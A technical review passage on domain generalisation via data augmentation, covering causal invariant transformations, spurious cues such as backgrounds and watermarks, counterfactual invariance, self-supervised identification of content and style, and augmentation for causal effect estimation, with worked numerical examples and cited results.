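With this method, people don't have to write g as a formula or infer it by comparing several domains. Wang and colleagues illustrate the first advantage with photographs of cows, treating the cow's outline as the causal feature. The outline depends on different pixels in each photograph, but anyone can see that a new background doesn't change it. Wang and colleagues add that any guarantee needs some prior assumption, and that the alternatives, such as a causal graph that can't be tested with the data, are often harder to justify.

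A more direct use of Lemma 1 is to search for a function with the right invariances and then train a predictor on its output. This search can still be hard, but constraining the predictor itself, as in Theorem 3, makes it unnecessary.

People can have good reason to trust an individual transformation, because they can look at two photographs and judge whether the cow is the same. They have less reason to claim that a set of transformations is complete. We can infer little about what else is irrelevant from knowing that the background is, and people may not notice every other cue that a network could use.

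### Transformations in place of diverse domains

Vuong and colleagues connect transformations with the older strategy of collecting many training domains. In their model, causal factors and environmental factors, such as the background, together produce each input. They call a set of training domains sufficient and diverse if it contains every combination of causal and environmental factors.

They prove that access to all causal invariant transformations is equivalent to having such domains. The transformations can replace the environmental factors of any input with any others. So if the training data contain every value of the causal factors, the transformed data contain every combination of causal and environmental factors. For example, if every horse in training stands on grass and every camel in the desert, swapping the backgrounds adds horses in the desert and camels on grass.

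The equivalence is about coverage, which is enough only if the label noise is independent of the background given the causal factors. This condition fails in the photo studio, where ERM learns the background rule even though the single training domain already contains all four combinations of animal and background. The swap still helps there because it identifies which photographs must receive the same answer, which coverage alone doesn't do.

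Vuong and colleagues also separate the conditions that generalisation requires from those that guarantee it. They seek a predictor that is optimal in every domain, which is a stricter goal than the best worst-case performance. Such a predictor must be optimal in all the training domains, and its internal representation must keep all the information the input contains about the causal factors. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For example, an image's raw pixels keep all of its causal information along with the background.

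Generalisation to new domains is guaranteed if a predictor is optimal in the training domains and one of three further conditions holds: its representation keeps only the causal factors, the training domains are sufficient and diverse, or the predictor is also optimal on the data produced by every causal invariant transformation. Nobody can verify these conditions with few training domains, so Vuong and colleagues see methods that aim at them as ways to narrow down the predictors that do well in training. Such a method helps if it excludes predictors that would fail in new domains, but it does harm if it also excludes every predictor that would succeed.

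A set of transformations can be incomplete or include invalid transformations, and these errors have different effects. A valid but incomplete set never excludes a predictor based on the causal feature, since that predictor is invariant to every valid transformation, but it may fail to exclude bad predictors. An invalid transformation can remove causal information and so violate a necessary condition. Vuong and colleagues give the example of changing an image's colours, which is harmless for many objects but not for traffic lights. They conclude that choosing augmentations requires some knowledge of the target domain.

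### When the set is too small

Suppose the studio also stamps a watermark on every photograph, with one design for horses and another for camels. The design matches the label in the logbook 90% of the time and, given that label, is independent of the shape and the background. The background swap is still the only transformation in the set.

A model that ignores the background can now use the shape, the watermark or both. The watermark is right and the shape is wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of photographs, and the reverse is true in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. The invariant rule with the lowest training error is therefore to always follow the watermark. This rule is 90% accurate in training and 10% accurate in a domain where the watermark matches the label 10% of the time.

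ERM without any transformations would use all three cues. The most accurate rule in training is then a majority vote, since any two of the cues outweigh the third. The accuracies are as follows:

| Domain | ERM (majority vote) | Invariant to background (watermark rule) | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 97% | 90% | 80% |
| Background agrees 10%, watermark 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% |
| Background agrees 95%, watermark 10% | 78% | 10% | 80% |

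Making the model ignore the background helps when the background reverses, but severely hurts performance when only the watermark does. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in image benchmarks, where reducing a model's reliance on one spurious feature increased its reliance on others.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) derives a general rule for a simple model in which the cues are independent given the label. A cue that agrees with the label with probability p gets weight log(p/(1 − p)). The weights are 1.39 for the shape, 2.94 for the background and 2.20 for the watermark. Training on data with randomised backgrounds reduces the background's weight to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. Accuracy then falls on photographs where the shape and background together had outweighed a misleading watermark. It never falls on the worst group,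 the photographs where every spurious cue is misleading.

The same rule shows that a set of transformations doesn't always have to be complete. The shape determines the model's yes-or-no answer as long as its weight exceeds the total weight of the spurious cues that no transformation changes. An unchanged watermark that matched the label only 75% of the time would have a weight of 1.10, so the model would still answer according to the shape, though the watermark would affect its confidence. Two unchanged cues that each matched the label 70% of the time would be worse, because their combined weight is 1.69.

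Alavi also tested this on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water. The background matched the label in 95% of the photographs, and a watermark matched it in 90%. Training on swapped backgrounds reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs where only the watermark didn't match the label. This drop was much smaller than in the studio example, probably because the bird always matched the label. When the transformations covered both cues, accuracy on the worst group was 98.2%, compared with 66.5% for ERM.

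### When the set is too large

The rotations that Wang and colleagues offer as harmless for handwritten digits include one by 180 degrees, which turns a 6 into a 9. A model invariant to that rotation has to give both digits the same answer. On a dataset made up equally of 6s and 9s, it is right half the time, which is no better than chance.

With all ten digits in equal numbers, the damage is easier to miss. The model can still classify the other eight perfectly and guess between 6 and 9, for an average accuracy of 90%. (A real network might do slightly better, since people don't write a 9 exactly like an upside-down 6.)

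A fall in training accuracy does not by itself show that a transformation is invalid. The invalid rotation lowers the best possible accuracy on the ten digits from 100% to 90%, but the valid background swap also lowers the best possible accuracy in the studio, from 95% to 80%. The fall is informative only if we know how noisy the labels are. If the causal feature determines the label perfectly, valid transformations cannot lower the best possible accuracy, so frequent confusion between 6 and 9 would suggest that a transformation is invalid.

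A transformation can be valid in principle but go wrong on some examples, which is a particular risk when software edits the images. Suppose a fraction δ of the studio's edits replace the animal as well as the background but keep the old label. The shape then matches the label with probability 0.8 − 0.6δ. If the edits randomise every spurious cue, shape remains the best guide as long as δ is below 50%. If they leave unchanged a watermark that matches the label 75% of the time, the model switches to the watermark once δ exceeds about 8%. Alavi proves more generally that the more spurious cues the edits leave untouched, the fewer wrong edits the model can tolerate.

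With noiseless labels, one wrong edit can be enough to make a classifier rely on a watermark instead of shape. Suppose shape and watermark both match the label in every original photograph, and one edit turns a horse into a camel but keeps the horse label and watermark. If a model ignores the background and fits this example, it must classify every camel with a horse watermark as a horse. In Alavi's linear model, a classifier that fits all the edited data with the largest possible margin then gives shape no weight. Alavi recommends checking the edits, and using regularisation and early stopping so that the model doesn't have to fit every wrong one.

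### Causal values that are absent from training

Adding transformations can't make up for an animal missing from the training data, because no causal invariant transformation turns a horse into a zebra. Invariance requires the model to give the same answer for a zebra on grass and the same zebra in the desert, but it doesn't determine what that answer should be.

The limit also applies to numerical features. In the triangle example, suppose the training data contain only triangles with areas below 10. Invariance then requires all triangles of area 50 to get the same prediction, but the training loss does not constrain that prediction. A model might extrapolate correctly if the relation between area and label is simple enough, but that simplicity is a further assumption.

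Vuong and colleagues assume that the training domains together contain every value of the causal factors. They cite earlier work showing that generalisation can be impossible without this, even in a simple linear setting, and evidence that neural networks trained by gradient descent cannot learn many nonlinear functions outside the range of their training data.

Several training domains can each supply values that the others lack, whereas a single domain has to contain them all. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* notes that its support condition can be relaxed if a nearly optimal predictor is good enough. For example, if 2% of the animals in a new domain belong to unfamiliar species, the guarantee can still cover the other 98%.

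### Why the direction of causation matters

Sometimes people know which attribute should be irrelevant but cannot produce the transformed inputs. For example, it is hard to write a program that reverses the sentiment of any product review and changes nothing else. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) studies what a learner can do in this case if the dataset records the attribute, Z.

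They call a predictor counterfactually invariant if its output would have been the same had Z been different. This implies that certain quantities are statistically independent, and a training penalty can enforce that independence without any transformed copies. Which independence to enforce depends on how the data arose:

- If the label causes the input, the output must be independent of Z among examples with the same label. For instance, a reviewer's star rating influences the text of the review.
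- If the input causes the label and a common cause links Z to the label, the output must be independent of Z overall. For instance, readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it, and the type of product may influence both the votes and the review's sentiment.
- If the input causes the label but the link comes from the way people selected the examples, the output must again be independent of Z among examples with the same label, provided that the link is purely spurious.

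In the original photo studio, the staff choose the background according to the label. Shape and background are independent among photographs with the same label, but they match in 77% of all photographs. A penalty on overall dependence would therefore count against the shape rule and could lead to rejecting it, even though it is the right predictor.

In a second studio, the staff choose the background at random, but the assistant at the grass backdrop labels 40% of camels as horses, and the one at the desert backdrop labels 40% of horses as camels. The shape still matches the label 80% of the time. Shape and background are now independent overall, but not among photographs with the same label. Among photographs labelled "horse", 62.5% of the horses and all of the camels are on grass. A penalty on dependence within each label would therefore count against the shape rule.

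The background swap gives the right constraint in both studios. This is an advantage of explicit transformations, since nobody has to work out why the background correlates with the label.

Veitch and colleagues found that the choice of penalty also matters in practice. In one experiment, a language model used the text of a review to predict whether the product was tagged "Clothing", and was meant to ignore sentiment. The product influences the text, so the theory recommends making predictions independent of sentiment within each label. The penalty for this made the predictions less sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives, whereas the penalty on overall dependence made them more sensitive.

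Counterfactual invariance can also discard useful information. Veitch and colleagues suggest that an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A predictor of helpfulness that is invariant to enthusiasm must then ignore the extra detail, even though it is useful in every domain. In Wang and colleagues' terms, a change in enthusiasm that also changes the detail is not a causal invariant transformation, because detail is part of g, but swapping a few adjectives could still be one.

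### What training data can test

Held-out examples from the training domains can show whether a model predicts well there. They also make it easy to test whether the model is invariant to the listed transformations on those inputs. This test applies each transformation and compares the outputs, so it doesn't need labels.

Tests of statistical independence are much weaker. Suppose a classifier in the second studio answers "horse" for a horse on grass or a camel in the desert, and "camel" otherwise. It answers "horse" for half the photographs on each background, so its output is independent of the background, yet swapping the background changes every answer. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that, for any non-constant yes-or-no predictor, no set of independence conditions bounds how often its answer would stay the same if the attribute changed. Veitch and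 colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient, though enforcing the appropriate one reduced sensitivity to such changes in their experiments.

Training data cannot show that a transformation preserves g. People can check a sample of the edited images, as Alavi proposes. If they examine 50 random edits and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5.8% of such edits are wrong. But this check relies on people recognising the causal feature.

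Data from one domain also can't show that the set is complete. A second domain might reveal an omission. If the watermark matched the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 70% in another, the watermark rule would be 20 points less accurate in the second, which might prompt someone to investigate. But a watermark that was equally reliable in every training domain would go unnoticed, so adding domains can't show that the set is complete either.

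Whether the training data contain all the relevant causal values depends on the new domain, which is by definition unavailable during training. The direction of causation also can't generally be identified from the distribution of inputs and labels, but how the data were collected often settles it. For example, Veitch and colleagues use a dataset of sentence pairs in which annotators received a label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the label came before the sentence.

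## What can be identified from pairs of augmented examples

Harmless transformations can be useful even without labels. In self-supervised learning, a model trains on unlabelled examples, often by learning to represent two augmented versions ("views") of each image similarly. A classifier can then be trained on the representation with relatively few labels. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, such a representation contains everything that the augmentations never change, and nothing else.

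### A model of the two views

In their model, two groups of hidden variables generate each image. The content c is the same in both views, while the style may change from s to s̃. A function f produces the first view, x = f(c, s), and the second, x̃ = f(c, s̃). If the augmentation replaces the background of an animal photograph, c includes the animal's shape and s is the background.

The theorem makes four main assumptions:

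- The function f is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so an image determines its content and style.
- Content and style are continuous, and almost every combination of their values has positive probability density.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, alone or with others, and its new value can fall anywhere in some neighbourhood of the old one.
- The number of content variables, n, is known.

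The third assumption plays the same role as a causal essential set, because a chain of small style changes can turn any style into any other. The second assumption ensures that the images along such a chain also occur in the training data. The consistency penalty of Wang and colleagues doesn't guarantee this.

### Why agreement between views recovers content

An encoder g maps each image to n numbers between 0 and 1. Training minimises

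E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

The first term penalises disagreement between the views. On its own it would allow "collapse", where the encoder gives every image the same output. The entropy H prevents this by rewarding outputs that are spread out. H is zero if the outputs are uniform over their range and negative otherwise, so the loss can't go below zero.

The proof first shows that some encoder achieves zero loss. With one content variable, such as an animal's height, the encoder can output its percentile. This output is uniformly distributed, and it is the same for both views because they show the same height. With several variables, the encoder can output the percentile of each one given those before it. Any other encoder that minimises the loss must therefore also produce matching outputs for both views and distribute them uniformly.

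Suppose the output depended on a style variable. Then for some image, a small change in that variable would change the output, and by continuity the same would be true of similar images. Pairs of views that differ in this way have positive probability, so their outputs wouldn't always match. The output is therefore a function h of the content c alone. A smooth function that turns the distribution of c into a uniform one of the same dimension must be invertible here, so h loses no content. This result, g(x) = h(c) with h invertible, is called block identifiability.

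Contrastive learning approximates this objective in practice. It makes the representations of two views of the same image similar and those of different images dissimilar. With an unlimited number of other images for comparison, its usual loss, InfoNCE, amounts to an agreement term plus an entropy term.

The proof does not require content and style to be independent. Content may even cause style, as when an animal's species affects where people photograph it. The pairs show what can change while content stays fixed, even if content and style are correlated across images. But the second assumption limits this dependence, because it requires every combination of content and style to be possible.

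In a simulation with five content and five style variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues predicted the true variables from the learned representation and scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the mean. When all the variables were independent, R² was 1.00 for content and 0.07 for style. When the variables within each group were correlated and style also depended on content, R² was 0.99 for content and 0.80 for style. The style score of 0.80 is consistent with the theorem, since much of the style can be predicted from content in this case.

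Correlations within the groups alone also raised the style score, to 0.37, probably because correlated content needs fewer than five dimensions, which leaves room for style. Encoders with too many outputs also picked up style, because more information means higher entropy, and those with too few lost some content, so n must be known.

### Why the individual factors stay mixed

Block identifiability does not separate the content variables from one another. Suppose the content is an object's horizontal and vertical position. One encoder might output the two positions and another their sum and difference. Both outputs carry the same information and agree equally well across views, so the pairs give no basis for choosing between the encoders.

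*Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) separates such factors by letting them vary between views too. Suppose an object is shifted at random, with variance a horizontally and b vertically. The covariance between the sum and the difference of the two shifts, each divided by √2, is (a − b)/2. If a and b are equal, the sum and difference vary independently, just as the original positions do. But if the ratio of a to b differs between images, any fixed way of mixing the positions gives coordinates that are correlated in some images. Smith proves that, for Gaussian content, each factor can be identified up to order, scale and shift using recorded augmentation strengths, if the factors' variances respond differently to those strengths.

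Smith tested this on simple images of shapes, with augmentations that targeted horizontal position, vertical position and size. Varying the strengths of the augmentations between images raised the average correlation between learned coordinates and true factors from 0.84 to 0.93. The accuracy of predicting the factors from the whole representation hardly changed (R² went from 0.88 to 0.85). At the largest variation tested, the correlation fell to 0.58.

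Domain generalisation rarely needs this separation, since a flexible classifier can use the positions or their sum and difference equally well. It matters much more whether the block contains the right variables.

### Content is whatever the augmentations leave alone

Here the augmentations, not labels, define "content." If they never change the watermark in the photo studio, the watermark is content, and the theorem guarantees that the representation keeps it. The entropy term rewards keeping any detail that the two views share, whether or not it predicts a label.

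The background of a photograph can be such a detail. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, point out that cropping and colour changes leave both views with the same background. They used an image generator to paint four new backgrounds around each object, then trained an encoder to match versions of the same object. On photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, accuracy on the worst group was 92.5%, compared with 89.6% when they skipped the matching step and trained directly on the generated images with labels. The comparison is somewhat biased towards matching, because that step also gave the model ten more epochs of training.

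Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, had already noted that choosing augmentations implicitly defines content and style. In their causal argument for self-supervised learning, augmentations simulate interventions on style, and only content affects the later tasks. Their method, ReLIC, treats every image as its own class and penalises differences between predictions under different augmentations, like a consistency penalty without human labels.

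Telling every image apart is the most detailed version of any classification task. Mitrovic and colleagues prove that a representation that supports style-invariant predictions for this task also supports them for coarser ones, such as telling dogs from giraffes. On tests of robustness to altered images, their method, ReLIC, had an error 4.9 percentage points lower than a supervised baseline.

Unlike the later theorem, their argument assumes content and style are independent and doesn't establish which hidden variables the model recovers. They also argue that contrastive learning needs an explicit invariance penalty to guarantee generalisation. The later theorem suggests that the contrastive loss can be enough without one, but only at its exact optimum and with unlimited comparison images.

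### Testing augmentations on rendered objects

Von Kügelgen and colleagues built the Causal3DIdent dataset to see what common augmentations isolate. Each image shows one of seven objects, such as a teapot, a hare or a cow, above a coloured ground and under a coloured spotlight. Besides the object's class, ten numbers determine the image: three for the object's position, three for its rotation, one for the spotlight's position, and one each for the hues of the object, spotlight and ground. Some of these factors depend on others; for example, hares tend to match the colours of their surroundings.

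The researchers trained an encoder with eight outputs by contrastive learning. They made the views either with ordinary image augmentations or by re-rendering the scene with new values for chosen factors. The second method is closer to the theoretical model. The table gives accuracy for class (chance is 0.14) and R² for the other factors.

| How the views differ | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Spotlight hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
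|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Image rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| New hues, rendered again | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
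| New positions, rendered again | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.29 |

The augmentations mostly removed the expected factors. Colour distortion removed the hues, and crops removed the object's position. Rotating the image removed both the object's rotation and its position, because turning an image also moves the objects in it. This makes it hard to design an image augmentation that changes exactly one factor.

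The theorem predicts that the encoder will retain class in every row, since none of these augmentations changes it. But with small crops alone, class accuracy was no better than chance, and the encoder kept only the background hue. That hue is often enough to match two views of the same image, so the encoder seems to have learned it as a shortcut. Adding colour distortion removed the shortcut, and class accuracy rose to 100%.

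Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe class as the only content variable under this combination, but the table doesn't quite support that. The spotlight's position had an R² of 0.93 and is independent of class in this dataset, so the encoder must have kept information about more than class.

When the pairs were made by rendering the scene again, the encoder always preserved class but not all the other content. When only the positions changed, it should also have preserved the spotlight's hue and the object's rotation, but their R² values were 0.00 and 0.29, even though its eight outputs had room for all the unchanged factors. In this case, the encoder came closer to keeping only content than to keeping all of it.

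The failures have several possible causes. Colour distortion produces combinations of colours that the renderer never would, so the augmented images don't fit the model. Image augmentations also tend to change several factors together, which may violate the assumption about style. The theorem assumes continuous variables, but class is discrete. Real training also uses limited data and may not find the best encoder.

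### Relaxing the division into content and style

Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, argue that real augmentations change all the hidden variables, but to different degrees. A severe crop, for instance, can leave only a few pixels. Their version of the contrastive loss learns how strongly the views should agree along each dimension. They prove that it recovers all the hidden variables, up to rotations and reflections among those that vary equally, if the variables are uniformly distributed on a sphere and change in a particular way. On two standard image datasets, it recovered more information about the images than the usual InfoNCE loss but made classification less accurate.

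*The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) shows that recovering the whole latent space, including the distances within it, requires that the views of an example be able to reach every part of that space. If some factors stay fixed, a distorted representation can have a lower contrastive loss than a faithful one. A corrected loss makes the faithful representation optimal again, but it may not be the only optimum, so the network's architecture influences which one it learns. This is consistent with the block theorem, which recovers only the fixed factors and allows any invertible distortion of them.

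Views can also come from sources other than augmentation. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) identifies content and style from several domains whose styles have sufficiently different distributions, without assuming that the hidden variables are statistically independent. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) cautions that guarantees for designed augmentations don't apply to views that come with the data. For example, someone using photographs and their captions has to argue that the two share the right content.

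### Invariances that need not be causal

*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) derives 30 existing identification results from two requirements. The relevant part of the representation must respect a stated invariance, and it must keep all the information about the hidden variables the invariance applies to. Together, these requirements recover those variables as a block, provided the invariance fails for any function that also depends on other variables. The theorem about views meets this condition by assuming that every style variable can change.

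The invariance can take several forms. Two views may share the exact values of some variables, or two domains may share only the distribution of those variables. In a time series, the way some variables depend on the previous step may stay the same. In invariant risk minimisation, the invariant quantity is the risk of the best classifier.

These invariances don't have to come from a realistic causal intervention. Yao and colleagues tested this with three variables, where the first influences the second and the second influences the third. They gave the second variable new random values but kept the third dependent on the old ones, which makes no causal sense. The distributions of the first and third variables stayed the same, so the theory predicts that a model can recover them. It did, with R² values of 0.86 and 0.87, compared with 0.07 for the second variable.

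An augmentation therefore only has to leave the right variables unchanged. If it pastes a camel onto a lawn, the resulting scene doesn't have to be one that could occur. We can't tell from invariance between unlabelled views alone whether the unchanged variables determine the label.

The variables that change between the two examples are generally not identifiable. Yao and colleagues show that they can be recovered from the rest of the encoding only if they are independent of the unchanged variables and the encoder keeps all the information in the input.

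### What labels add

Supervised training with a consistency penalty only has to keep what helps predict the label, whereas in the self-supervised theorem, the representation recovers all the content, including parts that are irrelevant to the label.

Supervised training doesn't need the entropy term to prevent collapse, because a constant output usually predicts the labels badly. The labels also determine which part of the content is useful. In Yao and colleagues' terms, the representation has to keep information about the label instead of all the information about the unchanged variables.

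The supervised theorem of Wang and colleagues assumes that there is a causal essential set, that labels follow the structural model, and that the causal values in new domains also occur in training. It doesn't assume smooth rendering, continuous variables or a known number of content variables. The self-supervised theorem needs no assumptions about labels, but only because it doesn't cover predicting them. Training a classifier on the representation requires such assumptions.

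In the watermark example, an ideal self-supervised representation contains both shape and watermark. A classifier trained on it with the studio's labels would learn the watermark rule, just as the supervised model does. But the representation would still contain the shape, so retraining only the classifier would be enough, given new labelled data in which the watermark does not predict the label. A supervised model that relied only on the watermark might have discarded the shape, and would then need retraining from the images.

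## Controlled experiments with a known causal feature

In a simulation, the experimenters choose the causal feature. They can then reverse a spurious correlation, keep everything else fixed, and compare the model's error with the lowest error that the causal feature allows. Nobody can write down the causal feature of a photograph, so a good score on photographs from a new domain does not show why a model did well. The simulation leaves open how often real data resemble it.

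### Predicting the area of a triangle

Wang and colleagues tested their method on the triangle example, with random pairs of points as inputs. The label is twice the area of the triangle, plus noise of variance 1. Part of the noise depends on a spurious feature, the direction from the origin to the midpoint of the two points. This direction accounts for a fraction a²/(a² + 1) of the noise variance, where a is a parameter that sets the strength of the dependence. Changing the sign of a reverses the relation.

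In training, a is −3, so the direction accounts for 90% of the noise. A predictor that made perfect use of both area and direction would have a squared error of 0.1, compared with 1 for a predictor that used only the area. If a changed to +3, the first predictor's error would rise to 3.7, while the second's would stay at 1.

Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 training examples, fitted a model built from quadratic functions of the coordinates, and repeated this 200 times. They compared four training losses:

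- the ordinary average error (ERM)
- the average error over the original examples and copies made with five area-preserving transformations
- the largest of the average errors under each transformation
- the RICE loss, which adds a consistency penalty to the ordinary error.

Of the four methods, ERM had the lowest error when the spurious correlation in the test data was similar to that in the training data, and the highest when the correlation reversed. RICE had the lowest worst-case error. Its error hardly changed with *a* and stayed close to 1, the lowest a predictor can achieve without the direction.

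The five transformations include only one rotation, by 15 degrees, and are not a causal essential set. They were enough here because the model is so simple. As both points rotate about the origin, the model's output follows a smooth curve with at most a few kinks. Such a curve can repeat every 15 degrees only if it is constant, so if the 15-degree rotation never changes the output, no rotation does. A large neural network could learn a pattern that repeats every 15 degrees, so it would need more transformations.

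### Coloured digits and their uncoloured originals

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues coloured handwritten digits. In training, each of the ten digits had its own two foreground colours and two background colours. The test images had random colours. They used the original white-on-black digit as the transformed copy of each coloured image.

RICE reached 96.9% accuracy on the test images, while ERM reached 13.3%, barely better than guessing. Five other methods scored between 14.1% and 28.1%, including invariant risk minimisation (IRM) at 15.8%.

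All the methods trained on the same images, including the white-on-black digits and their labels, but only RICE used the pairing between each coloured image and its original. The ERM baseline was therefore a form of plain augmentation, and it failed badly. Plain augmentation works for the horses and camels because a horse moved from grass to desert contradicts the background rule. Here, the white-on-black digits have none of the colours that a colour rule uses, so they don't contradict it, and a network can fit all the training data by following colour where there is colour and shape where there isn't. The consistency penalty rules this out by requiring the same output for a coloured digit and its original.

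The gap of 83.6 percentage points measures the value of having pairs with the colour already removed. It doesn't show that a penalty would beat plain augmentation with randomly recoloured digits, since the recoloured copies would contradict the colour rule.

The transformation is also unusually informative because it sends every colouring of a digit to the same image. Like the map in the proof of Theorem 2, it is therefore a version of the causal feature. Anyone who could compute it for new images could remove the colour from the test digits and use an ordinary digit classifier.

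### Hidden causes of both input and label

Wang and colleagues' theorems require label noise to be independent of the causal feature. Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) drop this requirement in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*. In their model, the label is Y = f(X) + ξ, where f is the effect of the input on the label and ξ is everything else that affects it. A hidden variable C, called a confounder, can influence both X and ξ. The aim is to learn f, which gives the average label if an experimenter were to set the input directly.

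Setting the input X by hand would break its link with C, and augmentation can partly break that link using existing data. Suppose a transformation G leaves f unchanged, so that f(GX) = f(X). If some process in the world had applied G to each input before the input affected the label, the label would have been the same. The augmented examples therefore have exactly the distribution that this intervention would have produced. Akbar and colleagues call it a "soft" intervention because it changes how the inputs arise without fixing their values.

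Known transformations can reduce a model's reliance on non-causal features, as a small example shows. Let Y = X₁ + C and X₂ = C + N, where X₁, C and N are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The training data include X₁, X₂ and Y, but not C. Linear regression correctly gives X₁ a weight of 1. It also gives X₂ a weight of 1/2, the covariance of X₂ and C divided by the variance of X₂, although X₂ has no effect on Y. Adding independent noise of variance s to X₂ is a valid transformation. It leaves the covariance at 1 but raises the variance to 2 + s, so the weight falls to 1/(2 + s).

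The table shows the squared error on inputs without added noise, both in the training domain and in a new domain where X₂ = −C + N.

| Variance of noise added to X₂ | Weight on X₂ | Error in training domain | Error in new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.63 | 1.63 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding noise to an unrelated third input changes nothing, because regression already gives that input a weight of zero. Adding noise to X₁, the true cause, would be an invalid transformation, and noise with a variance of 1 would halve the weight on X₁.

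### When augmentation improves the causal estimate

Akbar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear models with Gaussian variables, where the augmentation adds noise in directions that do not affect f. They measure a predictor h's error as the average of (h(X) − f(X))² over the training inputs. With unlimited data, plain augmentation never increases this error in their model.

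Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, c the covariances between the inputs and ξ, and Γ the covariance matrix of the added noise. ERM's weights differ from the true ones by an error b = Σ⁻¹c. With augmentation, the error becomes (Σ + Γ)⁻¹c. In suitable coordinates, augmentation divides each component of the error by 1 + d, for some d ≥ 0, so no component can grow.

The error stays the same only if Γb = 0, which means the added noise never changes b·X, the spurious part of ERM's prediction. A valid augmentation therefore helps exactly when it changes that part. Akbar and colleagues conclude that people may need to know the subject well enough to choose augmentations that target spurious features. Otherwise, they suggest using every valid augmentation available, since none should do harm.

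They state the exception slightly differently, and too broadly, saying that noise doesn't help if its directions are orthogonal to the covariances between the inputs and ξ. Suppose the small case has a third input, X₃ = N. It is independent of C, so by their condition noise on X₃ shouldn't help. But X₂ − X₃ equals C, so regression gives X₂ a weight of 1 and X₃ a weight of −1. Noise of variance 1 on X₃ changes these weights to 2/3 and −1/3, and reduces the error from 1 to 5/9. So an augmentation can help by disturbing an input that has no correlation with the label on its own.

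The guarantee also covers only the total error, not each weight. If the third input is instead a second noisy copy of C, X₃ = C + N′, ERM gives X₂ and X₃ a weight of 1/3 each. Adding noise of variance 2 to X₂ cuts its weight to 1/7 but raises the weight on X₃ to 3/7, much as the model in the photo studio came to rely on the watermark. The total error still falls, from 0.67 to 0.53. But in a new domain where only X₃ changes, to −C + N′, the augmented model's squared prediction error is 1.86, compared with 1.22 for ERM.

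### Augmentation settings as instruments

Economists often deal with hidden common causes by using an instrumental variable, which affects the input, is independent of these causes, and influences the outcome only through the input. Suppose someone wants to know how demand for a good affects its price, when the price also affects demand. A change in consumers' tastes can serve as an instrument if it shifts demand and has no other influence on the price. Dividing the change in price by the change in demand then gives the effect of demand on price.

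The random settings of an augmentation, such as the angle of a rotation, have most of the properties of an instrument. They change the input, and they are independent of the confounders because a computer drew them at random. But an instrument must also carry information about the outcome, and a valid augmentation leaves f(X) unchanged, so its settings carry none. In the small example, instrumental regression requires only that the average prediction not vary with the noise added to X₂. This sets the weight on X₂ to zero and leaves the weight on X₁ undetermined.

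Akbar and colleagues therefore minimise the instrumental-variable loss plus α times the ordinary loss on the augmented data. They call this IV-like regression. The first term penalises reliance on whatever the augmentation disturbs, and the second determines the other weights. They prove that, in their linear model, this method amounts to worst-case augmentation over a set of disturbances that grows as α shrinks.

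In that model it is also equivalent to plain augmentation with the noise variance multiplied by 1 + 1/α. With noise of variance 2 and α = 1/3, the weight on X₂ is 1/10, just as with noise of variance 8. If the RICE penalty uses the average squared discrepancy instead of the largest, a penalty weight of λ likewise has the effect of multiplying the noise variance by λ. With unlimited data, the three methods differ here only in how much they shrink the weight on X₂.

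### How the methods of Akbar and colleagues performed

The simulation had 32 inputs, 2,048 examples and noise in all 31 directions that do not affect f. ERM got worse as the confounding grew stronger. Plain augmentation came closer to f, and IV-like regression came closer still, while pure instrumental regression was unstable. Stronger noise helped, with diminishing returns. An intermediate α worked best, although with unlimited data a smaller α is always at least as good.

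This set-up favours augmentation. The 31 directions determine f up to scale, so they supply the causal feature and leave only one coefficient to learn. Results were similar when the augmentation covered about two thirds of the directions, chosen at random. If the confounder also affects the causal feature, that coefficient stays biased even with strong noise in all 31 directions, because a valid augmentation must leave the causal feature unchanged. Wang and colleagues' independence assumption rules out this problem.

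Akbar and colleagues also used measurements from a physical device. A laptop screen shows a 3 × 3 pixel image, a webcam records it, and a light sensor produces a voltage, which is the label. A hidden variable controls two small lamps, one shining on the webcam and one on the sensor. Because the dataset records that variable, they could estimate the true f by including the variable in a regression and then removing its contribution.

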